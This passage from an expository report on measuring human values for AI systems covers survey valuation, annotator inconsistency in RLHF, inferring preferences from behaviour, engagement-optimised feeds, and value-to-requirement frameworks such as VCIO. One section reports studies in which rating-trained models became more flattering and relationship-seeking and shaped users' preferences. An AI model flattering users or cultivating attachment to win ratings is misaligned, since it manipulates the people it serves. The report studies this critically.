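3. The participant explains why each feature does or doesn't matter, and can revise earlier answers.
4. The model asks about the example it is least sure of.
5. A language model uses the whole conversation to judge new cases on the participant's behalf.

In this study and a second one, in which 9 people judged dilemmas for a self-driving car, the system's judgments were 9–12% more accurate than those of a similar system without the reflective dialogue. Accuracy means agreement with each participant's own labels for 50 cases, which they assigned after the dialogue. If the model's suggestions in step 2 changed participants' opinions, their labels would have changed too, and the system would have scored well for predicting opinions it had helped to create. Researchers could test for this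 by giving some participants different suggestions and checking whether they reach different definitions of respect. They could also ask participants a month later whether they stand by their answers.

### Putting a price on a wilderness

Economists have used willingness-to-pay surveys for decades to value things that nobody sells, such as clean air or an undisturbed wetland. They describe an imaginary market and ask people what they would pay for a given improvement. An American court ruled in 1989 that such surveys have equal standing with evidence from people's actual behaviour when officials assess pollution damage.

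People often say they would pay hardly any more for a large amount of a good thing than for a small amount. Residents of Toronto were willing to pay almost as much to preserve fishing in a small part of Ontario as in all of the province's lakes. In a study that Baron cites, people would pay only 57% more to preserve 57 wilderness areas than to preserve one. The difference fell to 34% in the same study when people said yes or no to a given price, a format that some economists thought would be easier for them.

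This matters because officials usually need to apply a survey's result to an amount the survey didn't ask about. Baron gives an example with invented prices, in which people would pay $100 for a car safety device that prevents 4 injuries per 100,000 people and $120 for one that prevents 12. Preventing one injury is then worth $25 by the first answer and $10 by the second. An official who wants to value a device that prevents 8 injuries has no good reason to use either figure.

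One explanation is that people are paying for the satisfaction of contributing to a good cause, which doesn't depend much on the number of lakes. Baron doubts this because people are also insensitive to the amount when they only rate how important something is, and when they would be buying car safety for themselves. Gregory and colleagues suggest that people don't hold such values in the form of money. They cite an experiment in which people compared deaths from 34 causes with a standard loss to society, set at $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for the other. Both groups rated a death from alcohol at about 0.9 times the standard, which makes it worth $910,000 in the first group and $8,900 in the second. The groups agreed closely on which deaths were more serious, but the dollar amounts depended on the standard they were given.

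Estimates from these surveys agree to within about 50% with those from other methods, such as measuring what people spend on travelling to a lake. But some respondents give no usable number. In a survey on air quality, 35% of people either refused to name a sum or said zero, although they reported on other scales that they valued the improvement highly. If an analyst drops the refusals and takes the zeros literally, these people's concern disappears from the total.

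### Values that people refuse to trade

Some people refuse because they reject the exchange itself. Psychologists call a value protected when someone won't give it up for any benefit. A person may say, for example, that no economic gain could justify clearing an old forest. An economist who took this literally would have to record an infinite value, and one such answer among a thousand makes the average infinite. If somebody else says the same about human lives that the money could save, nobody can use the survey to choose between the forest and the lives.

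These refusals are often about actions more than outcomes. Baron and Leshner note that people who protect forests in this way tend to say they shouldn't buy shares in a logging company even if their purchase would not affect any trees.

Baron and Leshner tested how firm the refusals are. In their first experiment, 50 students considered 13 actions, such as electing a politician who had made racist comments or building a dam that threatened many fish with extinction. On average, they called 57% of these unacceptable no matter how great the benefits. An interviewer then asked them to think of benefits that would make the actions acceptable. The students could do so for about half of their refusals, but they withdrew only 10%.

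In a later experiment, some participants looked for exceptions to only half of the items. Refusals fell from 48% to 34% on those items and stayed about the same on the others (46% before, 47% after). Thinking of a specific exception therefore changes some people's minds about that item, but it doesn't lead them to reconsider their other refusals.

Protected values can also conflict with each other. Baron and Leshner asked people to imagine being US President and having to cut one of two programmes, such as famine relief or medical aid for the poor. When participants treated both programmes as protected, they saw nothing immoral in cutting either in 66% of cases. In 23% of cases they said such choices can always be avoided, about twice as often as for programmes they didn't treat as protected. In further experiments, people expressed fewer protected values when the harm was smaller or less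 likely.

Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are open to challenge and needn't always prevent a cost-benefit analysis. The results support this for some refusals, but most didn't change when participants were asked to think of an exception. The exceptions they gave were mostly of a particular kind, such as sacrificing some lives to save more, and accepting one of these doesn't put a price on a life. The challenge also applied only to refusals, since nobody asked participants who had accepted a trade to think of a case in which they would regret it.

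Suppose a resident says that no amount of activity on the platform could justify posting photos of the man in the bus shelter. When asked about exceptions, she might allow a photo if he went missing. This makes her rule more precise, but it doesn't mean that enough clicks would also persuade her. Decision Research's *Choices and Preferences* distinguishes trade-offs that are merely difficult, which people may welcome help with, from those that are truly taboo, where the interviewer has to respect the refusal.

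### The same kidney patients, several times over

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tested whether people give the same answer to a moral question when asked it again. Participants chose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. They knew eight things about each patient, including the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add, how much the patient used to drink, and past violent crimes. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients. Six of these came up twice in every session, with the layout varied so that people wouldn't recognise them. The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks and passed the attention checks.

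Participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. Someone who tossed a coin every time would do so about 35% of the time, so most participants were clearly not answering at random. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the features were more evenly divided.

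When an AI system is supposed to follow people's moral views, it matters why their answers change. Some participants relied on fewer features from one session to the next. They may have been getting tired, which would make their earlier answers the better guide, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make the later answers better. Keswani and colleagues couldn't tell which, because they had recorded mainly choices and few reasons. One type of model, trained separately on each person's choices, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable. The participants were laypeople judging invented patients, and doctors might be steadier.

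### Ratings with no opinion behind them

People sometimes answer questions on which they have no view. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers on several political issues correlated only weakly with their own answers to the same questions at another time. He concluded that many of them had no opinion. Answers given without an opinion are called non-attitudes, and people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

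Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that the same thing happens when annotators judge a model's responses for RLHF. They sort annotators' answers into four types, with examples in which one person rated the same exchange more than once on a scale up to 100:

- **Non-attitude:** the annotator has no preference. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.
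- **Constructed preference:** the annotator forms a view on the spot. A noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.
- **Measurement artefact:** the annotator is confused or not paying attention. A model merely repeated the user's words, and got 47 and 1.
- **Genuine preference:** the annotator has a real attitude, though it may not be fully formed. A model's agreement with a statement condemning people who lead insurrections got 63 and 85.

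Ghafouri and colleagues propose four consistency checks to tell these apart. A large change in someone's answer when researchers repeat a question later suggests a non-attitude. A change when they reword the question suggests a constructed preference, and a change when they reorder the options suggests careless answering. Researchers can also ask several questions about the same value. If the answers don't fit together, the person may have no coherent position or one that is still forming.

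The researchers tried the first check on PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of conversations with chatbots. In 44 cases, the same person had given identical exchanges ratings at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 of these cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine preference. These figures cover only the contradictory answers, not PRISM as a whole. The sorting also took some judgment, since the researchers counted an answer as a non-attitude largely when they could think of no reason to prefer one rating over another.

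People can rate a request differently when it is reworded. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across three pairs of requests with equivalent meanings, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

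None of the four checks is enough to detect annotators who understand the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical enough to act on. If a newcomer writes that she feels lonely, the first would favour a list of local clubs, the second some kind words, and the third an invitation for Tuesday. All three may want the best for her and answer consistently. A company that mistakes their disagreement for a difference in values might build three personalised models when it only needed a clearer question. It could find the source of the disagreement by asking the annotators what they took "helpful" to mean.

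### Whom a consistency filter removes

A company may want to remove annotators whose answers are unreliable. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated this with PluriHarms, using groups of five annotators, and report that filtering out the less consistent people flipped the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. In their detailed counts, 17 requests changed verdict when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 when only the less consistent half did. The more consistent half also gave harm ratings that were 13 points higher on average, so a company that kept only these people would end up with a stricter chatbot. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether that chatbot would be better, and nobody else has shown that it would be.

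The filter grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared how much a person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied in random samples of that person's ratings. It did not use repeated questions. Comparing ratings within a theme can penalise people for making distinctions. Suppose one annotator rates a request for help finding an old school friend as harmless and a request to track an ex-partner as dangerous. Her privacy ratings will vary widely. An annotator who gives every privacy request a 90 will look more consistent, though the first may have thought harder about them.

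Using repeated questions would avoid this problem but might still exclude thoughtful people. In the kidney study, participants who considered more features changed their answers more often, as did those who took longer to decide, though to a lesser degree. These are only correlations, and slow answers can also come from distraction. Still, a person who sees good reasons on both sides may well waver more than one who always picks the patient with more children.

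Some evidence suggests that the filter doesn't single out a social group. Age, education, income and political views explained almost none of the differences in consistency among the PluriHarms annotators. But none of these traits measures how hard someone finds it to express a value as a number.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that filtering can discard valid answers. As an alternative, they suggest giving less weight to inconsistent annotators. They also suggest offering an "unsure" option and reviewing flagged people before excluding anyone. By their estimate, repeating 5% of the questions to identify inconsistent annotators would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget, but learning why someone's answers changed requires talking to them. A resident who rates "belonging" at 2 in March and 6 in April may not care about it, or she may have been thinking in March of the community hall, where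 she feels unwelcome, and in April of her neighbours, whom she is fond of.

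## Inferring values from what people do

A platform can avoid some of the problems with questions by watching what people do. The resident who rates belonging at 2 one month and 6 another also opens the app most evenings, replies to a few posts and skips hundreds, and the database records all of it. This data is easy to collect because people produce it just by using the system. Satisfaction surveys produce orders of magnitude less data, according to *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022). Behavioural data also records real choices, such as a resident spending an evening reading about parking. If she says she would pay for a friendlier feed, she is describing a choice she has only imagined.

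Designers who rely on this kind of evidence usually assume that people's choices show what they want. Economists call this revealed preference.

### Identify, estimate, aggregate

Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, prefer behaviour to questionnaires because people's answers are often incomplete and don't match what they do in real life. By behaviour they mean both people's actions and the reasons they give for them. They divide value inference into three steps:

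1. **Identify** the values that matter in the situation. General lists are too broad for this, and priorities depend on context. Someone who usually puts freedom above safety may do the opposite in a pandemic.
2. **Estimate** how each person ranks these values. One technique is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act and works out which goals would explain the actions.
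3. **Aggregate** the individual rankings into one for the whole group, or into several if people fall into distinct camps.

Liscio and colleagues don't think a computer can do this alone. People find it hard to reason about their values and often hold them without putting them into words, so the values may not be evident in the data. Many people can say what they value only when they face a concrete case, and some values emerge only in discussion. Liscio and colleagues therefore want software agents to help people reflect and debate. In their example, an agent detects that the values it has inferred for a citizen called Amber differ from everyone else's. The agent's list of values may lack one she holds, or it may have inferred the wrong values from her behaviour. She may also dispute that she differs from the others. To find out, the agent asks her, for instance, why she voted for a proposal.

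Liscio and colleagues have not tested this proposal, and it gives up part of the advantage of inferring values from behaviour. Amber explains her vote in answer to the agent's question, so how the agent asks can influence what she says.

### One click, two explanations

The second step is difficult because the same behaviour fits very different goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person's observable actions as the result of two things nobody can observe, a reward function and a "planner". The reward function gives each possible action a number according to how much she wants it. The planner is the way she gets from her wants to her actions, including all her biases and mistakes.

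Suppose a resident always opens the thread about a burglary and never the one about a street party. Here are two explanations:

| What she wants | How she chooses | What she opens |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary thread +1, party thread −1 | Picks the highest number | Burglary thread |
| Burglary thread −1, party thread +1 | Picks the lowest number | Burglary thread |

The explanations attribute opposite wishes to her but predict exactly the same clicks. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any set of wants, some planner, meaning a rule for turning wants into actions, would produce that behaviour from those wants. More data won't help, because their proof assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

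Choosing the simplest explanation would not rule out the lower row, even though it seems absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Getting from the upper row to the lower takes only a couple of minus signs, so the two programs are about equally long. Some useless explanations are among the shortest, such as that the resident wants nothing and just does what she does, or that she wants exactly what she does and so never makes a mistake. A realistic account would have to include her particular weaknesses, such as how strongly an alarming headline attracts her late at night, and would probably be longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it would be longer but don't prove it, and their results also assume a reasonable choice of programming language.

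They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which cannot come from observation alone. People routinely make such assumptions. When somebody walks into a glass door, onlookers assume that she didn't mean to hit her head. An engineer who counts every click as a wish also makes a normative assumption, and it seems implausible because it implies that users never regret a click.

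A resident may well dislike burglary stories and still be unable to resist them. For a platform, this is a more realistic worry than people who pick what they want least, since no engineer would design a feed for such people.

### How watch time can rise while users lose

Kleinberg and colleagues built a mathematical model of such users. They assume the platform is designed only to make people happy, so the problem they describe does not depend on greed. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, although the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

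Suppose the neighbourhood platform starts showing short videos. In the model, each user has an impulsive side and a side that thinks ahead. If a video appeals to her impulsive side, she goes straight on to the next one. If it doesn't, her thoughtful side decides whether to stay. Four quantities matter:

- *v* is the value of a video to her thoughtful side, for as long as she is interested.
- *W* is what she would get from spending the same time elsewhere.
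- *q* is the probability, after each video, that she is still interested.
- *p* is the probability that a video catches her impulsive side. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

Her interest lasts for 1/(1 − *q*) videos on average, and each gives her a net benefit of *v* − *W*. After that she would like to leave, but impulse keeps her there for another *p*/(1 − *p*) videos on average, and each of these costs her *W*. Adding the two phases gives:

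videos watched = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *W* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

If the net benefit would be negative, she stays away altogether. With *v* = 2 and *W* = 1, the results are:

| Feed | *q* | *p* | Videos watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| Very moreish | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| Too moreish | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |
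| More interesting | 18/19 | 0 | 19 | 19 |

As the videos become more moreish, watch time nearly doubles and the user loses nine tenths of her benefit. An engineer who sees only watch time would think each change was an improvement, until the user suddenly quits. The platform can get her to watch at most 20 videos this way, at which point her net benefit is zero.

The bottom row shows why the engineer can't simply treat high watch time as a warning. A feed that holds her interest for longer also gets her to watch 19 videos, and she benefits from every one. The very moreish feed gets her to watch the same number, so the engineer can't tell from the count which feed the platform has built.

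Watch time can also mislead when users aren't acting on impulse, for example if a user has to watch a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. Kleinberg and colleagues show that watch time is a good guide if none of the videos gives viewers a strong urge to keep watching and all are about equally valuable.

The model itself makes the normative assumption that only the thoughtful side's preferences are the person's real ones. This is plausible for someone who meant to go to bed an hour ago, but less so for someone who plans every minute and for once enjoys wasting an evening.

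### What Twitter users said they wanted

The model shows that engagement can diverge from what users want, but not how often it does. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested for this divergence on Twitter (now X). In April 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes.

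In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed, to separate the algorithm's effect from the user's own choice of whom to follow. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order. For each one they reported the emotions it expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

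The algorithm's tweets were angrier than the chronological ones by 0.47 standard deviations, measured against the usual variation among the chronological tweets. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 in each case, and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Users wanted the algorithm's tweets very slightly more than the chronological ones overall (0.06), but they wanted its political tweets less (−0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so for political tweets, time spent was a poor guide to what users said they wanted.

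Milli and colleagues next simulated a feed that followed people's answers. They gave each tweet 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept each person's ten highest-scoring tweets. The tweets in this feed were less angry, partisan and hostile than those in the algorithm's feed.

However, asking people what they wanted made their feeds more pleasant for them without making the feeds fairer to anyone else. Nearly all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. A Democrat, for example, would see fewer insults against Democrats but about as many against Republicans.

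Many tweets had the same score, and the simulation had ordered these at random. When the researchers instead put tied tweets without hostility to the other side first, people saw much less of that hostility and no more tweets from their own side. To get this result, the researchers had to add a value they had chosen themselves.

The study ran for little more than two weeks, so it doesn't show long-term effects. Its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The simulated feed drew on only about 20 tweets per person, and the engagement algorithm had picked half of them. With a larger pool, people might have chosen civil tweets from the other side.

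### What leaves no trace

Even a complete record of what every user does would miss the values of people who don't use the platform. If a man who sleeps in a bus shelter has no account, a thread about him records only the reactions of the people discussing him. Stray and colleagues count non-users among the people whose values should matter in the design of a recommender system.

Collective goods are missing for a different reason. A resident can click on a post, but can't click to choose a neighbourhood where people trust each other. Even if everyone made the best choice for themselves, the two sides of a planning dispute could end up never reading each other's posts. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites research in which generative AI improved people's individual creative work but made the group's work more alike. Each person's record would show an improvement, and somebody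 would have to compare everyone's work to see the loss of variety.

Silence is hard to interpret too. When a tenant reads a thread about how tenants are ruining the street and doesn't reply, the database shows no reply whether she agrees with it, is afraid of the people posting, or has children to put to bed.

The same is true when people leave. In the model, a user may stay away because the videos are worthless to her, or because she likes them but knows she won't be able to stop. A platform would need to make its videos more interesting to win back the first user and less moreish to win back the second, but it can see only that neither opens the app.

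### Whether richer signals close the gap

Engineers could reply that no sensible platform relies on watch time alone. Kleinberg and colleagues agree that other signals help, and suggest several.

The platform can survey a small number of users after a session to check whether longer sessions leave them more satisfied. If satisfaction rises at first and then falls, the videos are probably valuable but moreish. The platform can also ask people how long they had wanted to stay. A user of the very moreish feed wanted about 10 videos and watched 19, and the platform can estimate *p* from the difference. It can also insert a suggested break. If many people leave as soon as the break appears, impulse probably kept them watching.

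Counting the people who leave also helps. Suppose two residents start on the original feed, one with *W* = 1 and the other with *W* = 1.5 because she has better things to do with her time. Each watches 10 videos. If the platform raises *p* to 0.8, the first resident watches 14 videos, while the second quits because her net benefit would be −1. Average viewing per active user rises from 10 to 14 videos, but total viewing falls from 20 to 14. A team that looks only at active users would see the rise and miss that the change made someone leave.

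These methods weaken Armstrong and Mindermann's objection because they add a reasonable normative assumption, that people's considered answers about their own time are worth believing. They still require judgment. For instance, a platform shouldn't simply minimise regretted time, because people who never visit have no time on it to regret. Explicit feedback is also rare on real platforms, as Milli and colleagues point out, so engagement remains the main target for ranking.

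Better signals can therefore show a lot about whether users are getting what they want for themselves, but they do much less for the man in the bus shelter or for trust between neighbours. Milli and colleagues had users' direct answers about every tweet, yet ranking by those answers barely changed hostility towards the other side.

### When the system changes what people want

All these methods look for wishes that people have before they use the system. But a question can help shape the answer, and a product that someone uses every day has far more time to help shape what they want.

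Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, measured such a change. In two experiments with 944 participants in the final analysis, people said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a chatbot or a human stranger, and were then randomly assigned to one or the other. After a five-minute conversation, 70.1% of those who had talked to the chatbot chose AI for the next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The effect also appeared among people who had originally wanted a human.

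A longer study with OpenAI followed 981 people who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Participants answered separately about whether they would choose AI or a human for discussing personal matters, so they could choose both. The share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The researchers assigned conversation topics at random. The share choosing AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2% among people who discussed personal topics, but hardly changed among those who discussed impersonal ones, going from 20.2% to 19.0%.

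These are stated preferences, and Shi and colleagues don't know whether people actually turned to their friends less often. After the short conversations, participants found the chatbot more supportive than they had expected, so the change may also have been a reasonable correction of a mistaken view.

Learning is a less convincing explanation for the results of Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In their main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to an AI model every weekday for four weeks. The researchers had adjusted the model's behaviour, which ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. At first people rated the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People also grew sadder about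 the conversations ending, especially with the warm versions. The month of use had no discernible benefit for their psychological or social health. A company that collected ratings after the first conversation would have overestimated how much people would like the warm versions later.

Companies train models on short-term ratings of this kind. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries compared several models without knowing which was which. They preferred models that the researchers had trained on earlier ratings, including the participants' own. But this training had also made the models more likely to flatter users and seek a relationship with them. Together, these studies suggest a loop in which people reward warmth, training produces more of it, and the warmer model makes people more attached, which affects what they reward next. No single study has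 followed the whole loop.

*PRISM-X* also contains some evidence that preferences last. Participants still preferred models trained on ratings they had given two years earlier to a generic model. But the model adapted to each person's own ratings did only slightly better than the one trained on everyone's ratings together, so the result is little evidence of whether any one person's preferences had stayed the same. Participants also viewed systems that ask for their preferences more favourably than systems that infer them from data such as chat history.

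Kanwal and Tran conclude more generally that if a system helps to form the preferences it learns from, satisfying those preferences doesn't show that it respects people, because it may have got them to want what it offers. They don't think systems can or should avoid all influence. Their proposals include limiting manipulation and asking whether people endorse the changes when they look back. They have not tested these proposals, and looking back has a weakness, since the system has also influenced the person who does it. For example, a resident who used to knock on her neighbours' doors might now prefer to talk to the platform's assistant. A year later she might sincerely say that she is glad of the change, and the team would still not know whether it had done her any good.

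## Choosing criteria, indicators and observables

Suppose the neighbourhood platform's team has asked residents what they value, watched what they do, and agreed that the platform should promote community well-being. Before the engineers can record anything, someone still has to decide what well-being means in this neighbourhood, what would count as achieving it, which sign to look for, and which readings are better than others. Two methods put these decisions in order. The values hierarchy of the Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel produces instructions for building something, and the German VCIO model produces graded answers that an inspector can check.

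### From a value to a design requirement

Van de Poel's hierarchy has values at the top, norms below them and design requirements at the bottom. Norms state what it takes to respect a value in a particular setting, and design requirements are specific enough for an engineer to follow. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) reports his example of a housing system for hens, where the value is animal welfare. One norm is that a hen should have enough living space, and another is that there should be laying nests. The norm about space leads to requirements for at least 450 cm² of floor per hen and a height of 40 cm over at least 65% of the area.

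A builder can check these figures with a tape measure, but 450 cm² is less than three quarters of a sheet of A4 paper, and a hen with that much room may not fare well. In the slides for a lecture called *Design for values*, Van de Poel wants designers to ask whether meeting a set of requirements would count as respecting the value. His hierarchy for biofuel shows why they should ask this about the whole set. Sustainability includes justice among people alive today, which leads to the norm that biofuel shouldn't raise food prices. One requirement is that the crop is inedible. This achieves little on its own, because farmers could grow the crop on land that used to produce wheat. A second requirement therefore rules out competition for farmland.

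Requirements, unlike values, can also be fully met. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026) describes norms as conditions to fulfil and values as objectives to pursue. Cages with 450 cm² and 900 cm² per hen meet the requirement equally, although the larger one is probably kinder to the hen. Norms may also fail to promote the values they were meant to serve, so someone has to keep checking them after the design is complete.

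Before writing any norms, the designer needs to know what the value means. Van de Poel (2024), in the handbook chapter *Design for values*, calls this conceptualisation. It is largely independent of the product, whereas specification, the translation into norms and requirements, depends on the setting. For privacy he finds at least three conceptions in the literature, and each leads to a different health app:

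| What privacy means | What the app needs |
|---|---|
| Secrecy: others don't know the information | Little personal data, anonymous storage where possible, and deletion after some time |
| Control: people decide who gets their data and why | A database of each user's choices, and an interface for changing them |
| Contextual integrity: data goes only where people find it fitting, for example to a doctor but not to an employer | Rules about data sharing, agreed in advance and built into the app |

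A team can agree on "privacy" and still disagree about what the programmers should do. For example, an app that deletes old data to keep it secret may delete records that a patient wanted to show her new specialist.

The Delft institute's post criticises the hierarchy diagram for omitting conceptualisation and proposes adding a level for it. How the designer conceptualises the hens' welfare can also change the cage. If welfare means being able to behave as hens do in nature, she will think about nests and floor space. If it means freedom from stress, she might measure stress instead and arrive at a different design.

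Designers can also use the hierarchy from the bottom up, by asking what a requirement is for. Suppose the neighbourhood platform requires real names. The team might answer that real names discourage insults, which serves residents' dignity, or it might find that they benefit only the advertising department. But the method starts after somebody has decided what to build. When a listener at the lecture asked whether people who care about animal welfare should design battery cages at all, Van de Poel agreed the question mattered but said his approach didn't cover it.

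### The four levels of VCIO

VCIO stands for values, criteria, indicators and observables. It comes from *From Principles to Practice* (2020) by the AI Ethics Impact Group, an interdisciplinary team led by VDE, a German engineering association, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation. In the group's tables, indicators are questions and observables are the possible answers, ordered from best to worst. A criterion usually needs several indicators, and one indicator can serve several criteria.

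Because the answers are graded, VCIO can distinguish a system that barely respects a value from one that respects it well, which a pass-or-fail requirement cannot do. The table below shows one branch of the group's transparency example.

| Level | Entry |
|---|---|
| Value | Transparency, meaning that people can explain and interpret the system, including its model and data |
| Criterion | The developer discloses where the data sets come from |
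| Indicator | "Is the data's origin documented?" |
| Best answer | Yes, the developer logs all training and operating data and keeps track of versions |
| Middle answer | Yes, but an intermediary such as the data supplier does this |
| Worst answer | No, nobody logs, controls or documents the data |

The group could have chosen differently in every row of the table. It took transparency to mean that people can understand the system, but it could also have included openness about who profits from it. The other criteria are accessibility and disclosure of the model's properties. Someone else might have put first that people learn when a computer has made a decision about them. The indicator covers documentation, but an assessor could instead pick ten records and try to trace them to their source. The order of the answers is also a judgment, because a supplier may keep better logs than the developer.

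The group calls its tables work in progress and says they are not detailed enough for direct use. Anyone who adopts them would have to make these decisions again for their own case.

### Why no level follows from the one above

The steps in VCIO are weaker than logical deductions. A person can, without contradicting herself, believe that transparency matters and reject the rule that developers must log their data. To get from the value to the rule, she needs a further claim, for example that people can't judge a system without knowing where its data came from. Engineers can help settle the factual part of this claim, but the rest concerns what people are entitled to know.

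The Impact Group concludes that each level needs fresh discussion, and that choosing an indicator is as much a value judgment as choosing a value. The choice of indicator is a second-order judgment about how to define, measure or weigh a value that people already accept.

The group illustrates this with a lake, an example it takes from the philosopher Christoph Hubig. Everyone agrees that sustainability matters and that it includes the lake's water quality. People who drink from the lake want good drinking water, while the fishers want water that supports the fish's food chain. Both can judge the water by its phosphate level, but a lower level is better for drinking water than for the fish population. If a laboratory reports that phosphate has fallen by half, both sides can trust the result and still disagree about whether water quality has improved. The local council can't settle that disagreement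 by taking another measurement. It has to decide how much each use of the lake matters, or find a range that both sides can accept.

Drinkers and fishers could both have endorsed water quality, and their disagreement appeared only when they worked down the levels from that value to phosphate. The Delft institute reports that van de Poel also suggests using his hierarchy to find such disagreements. Stakeholders may produce very different hierarchies, and comparing them shows whether they disagree about the meaning of a value, a norm, a requirement or a trade-off.

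Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, automate part of the search for conflicts. They write human values as goals alongside a system's technical goals and turn them into social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements. Software then checks these for contradictions while the system is still being designed. They demonstrated the approach on a network of medical body sensors. The software can detect a clash between two written requirements, but if nobody invited the fishers, their requirement won't be written down and the software can't detect conflicts with it.

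Requirements can also be compatible with each other and still miss the value. *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, by IoF2020, a European project on digital farming, takes user autonomy as an example. One norm is to refrain from steering users' decisions, and its requirements are to reveal the available options, give information about them, and show their pros and cons. A program that lists forty fertilisers with pros and cons for each would comply, but might leave a farmer no better able to choose.

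### Documents that nobody has to understand

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to decide on loans. The bank logs all the data and keeps every version, so the system gets the best answer in the branch above. A rejected applicant still doesn't know why they were turned down. The Impact Group says that a transparent system must be comprehensible to the people it affects, but this indicator records only that a document exists.

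Another indicator in the same table is whether the groups concerned find the explanations intelligible. For the best answer, somebody must have tested the explanations with these groups. A lower answer, which still begins with "yes", is that people can complain or ask if they don't understand. The bank could qualify for this answer by opening a helpline, even if callers still didn't understand the explanations afterwards.

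VDE later published a revised model, with answers graded from A to G, as the technical specification *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022). Of its 12 transparency indicators, four cover documentation of the data or the system, four cover who has access to these, and only two cover whether the system adequately informs its users and the people it affects. For an A on these two, the designers must have used feedback from those people, for example from a test or from experience with earlier products, but no particular share of them has to have understood the information.

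An indicator under accountability comes closer by measuring how much effort the intended user needs to understand the system. A system gets the top grade only if the user understands it without effort. But assessors can skip this indicator if the system doesn't leave the final decision to a person, and it doesn't cover people like the loan applicant, who never use the system.

Two inspectors will usually agree on whether a log exists, and a regulator who suspects that the bank's data was biased needs that log. Documentation is therefore a sensible indicator for the criterion that an investigator can trace the data, but a poor one for the criterion that an applicant can find out why the bank refused her. To test the second criterion, the bank could show its explanation to 50 people it has turned down and ask each what would have changed the decision. The observable would be the number who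 answer correctly.

The Impact Group warns that looking only at a company's processes may invite "fig leaf behaviour", especially from large companies with well-staffed compliance departments. To counter this, it combines questions about the process with questions about the system itself. That helps, but a document can also be enough to answer a question about the system, as when the assessor asks whether the system's characteristics are on file.

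### Adding principles between values and criteria

Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand (2025), in *Implementing AI ethics*, find the step from values to criteria too large. They understand a value as a desirable state, which doesn't specify what to do. Their version of the model, VPCIO, therefore adds principles between values and criteria. A principle is a statement of what is right to do, for example that the use of an AI system should be transparent. Published AI guidelines consist mostly of principles, and many of the same principles appear across them, so the model can draw on that consensus.

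VPCIO has three values: well-being, justice and understanding. Transparency, accountability, privacy and reliability, which were values in the 2022 specification, become principles. One branch under well-being runs as follows:

- **Principle:** enhance people's autonomy.
- **Criterion:** the system enhances human decision-making.
- **Indicator:** "Does the system encourage the user to make decisions?"
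- **Best answer:** yes, it fully supports autonomous decision-making.

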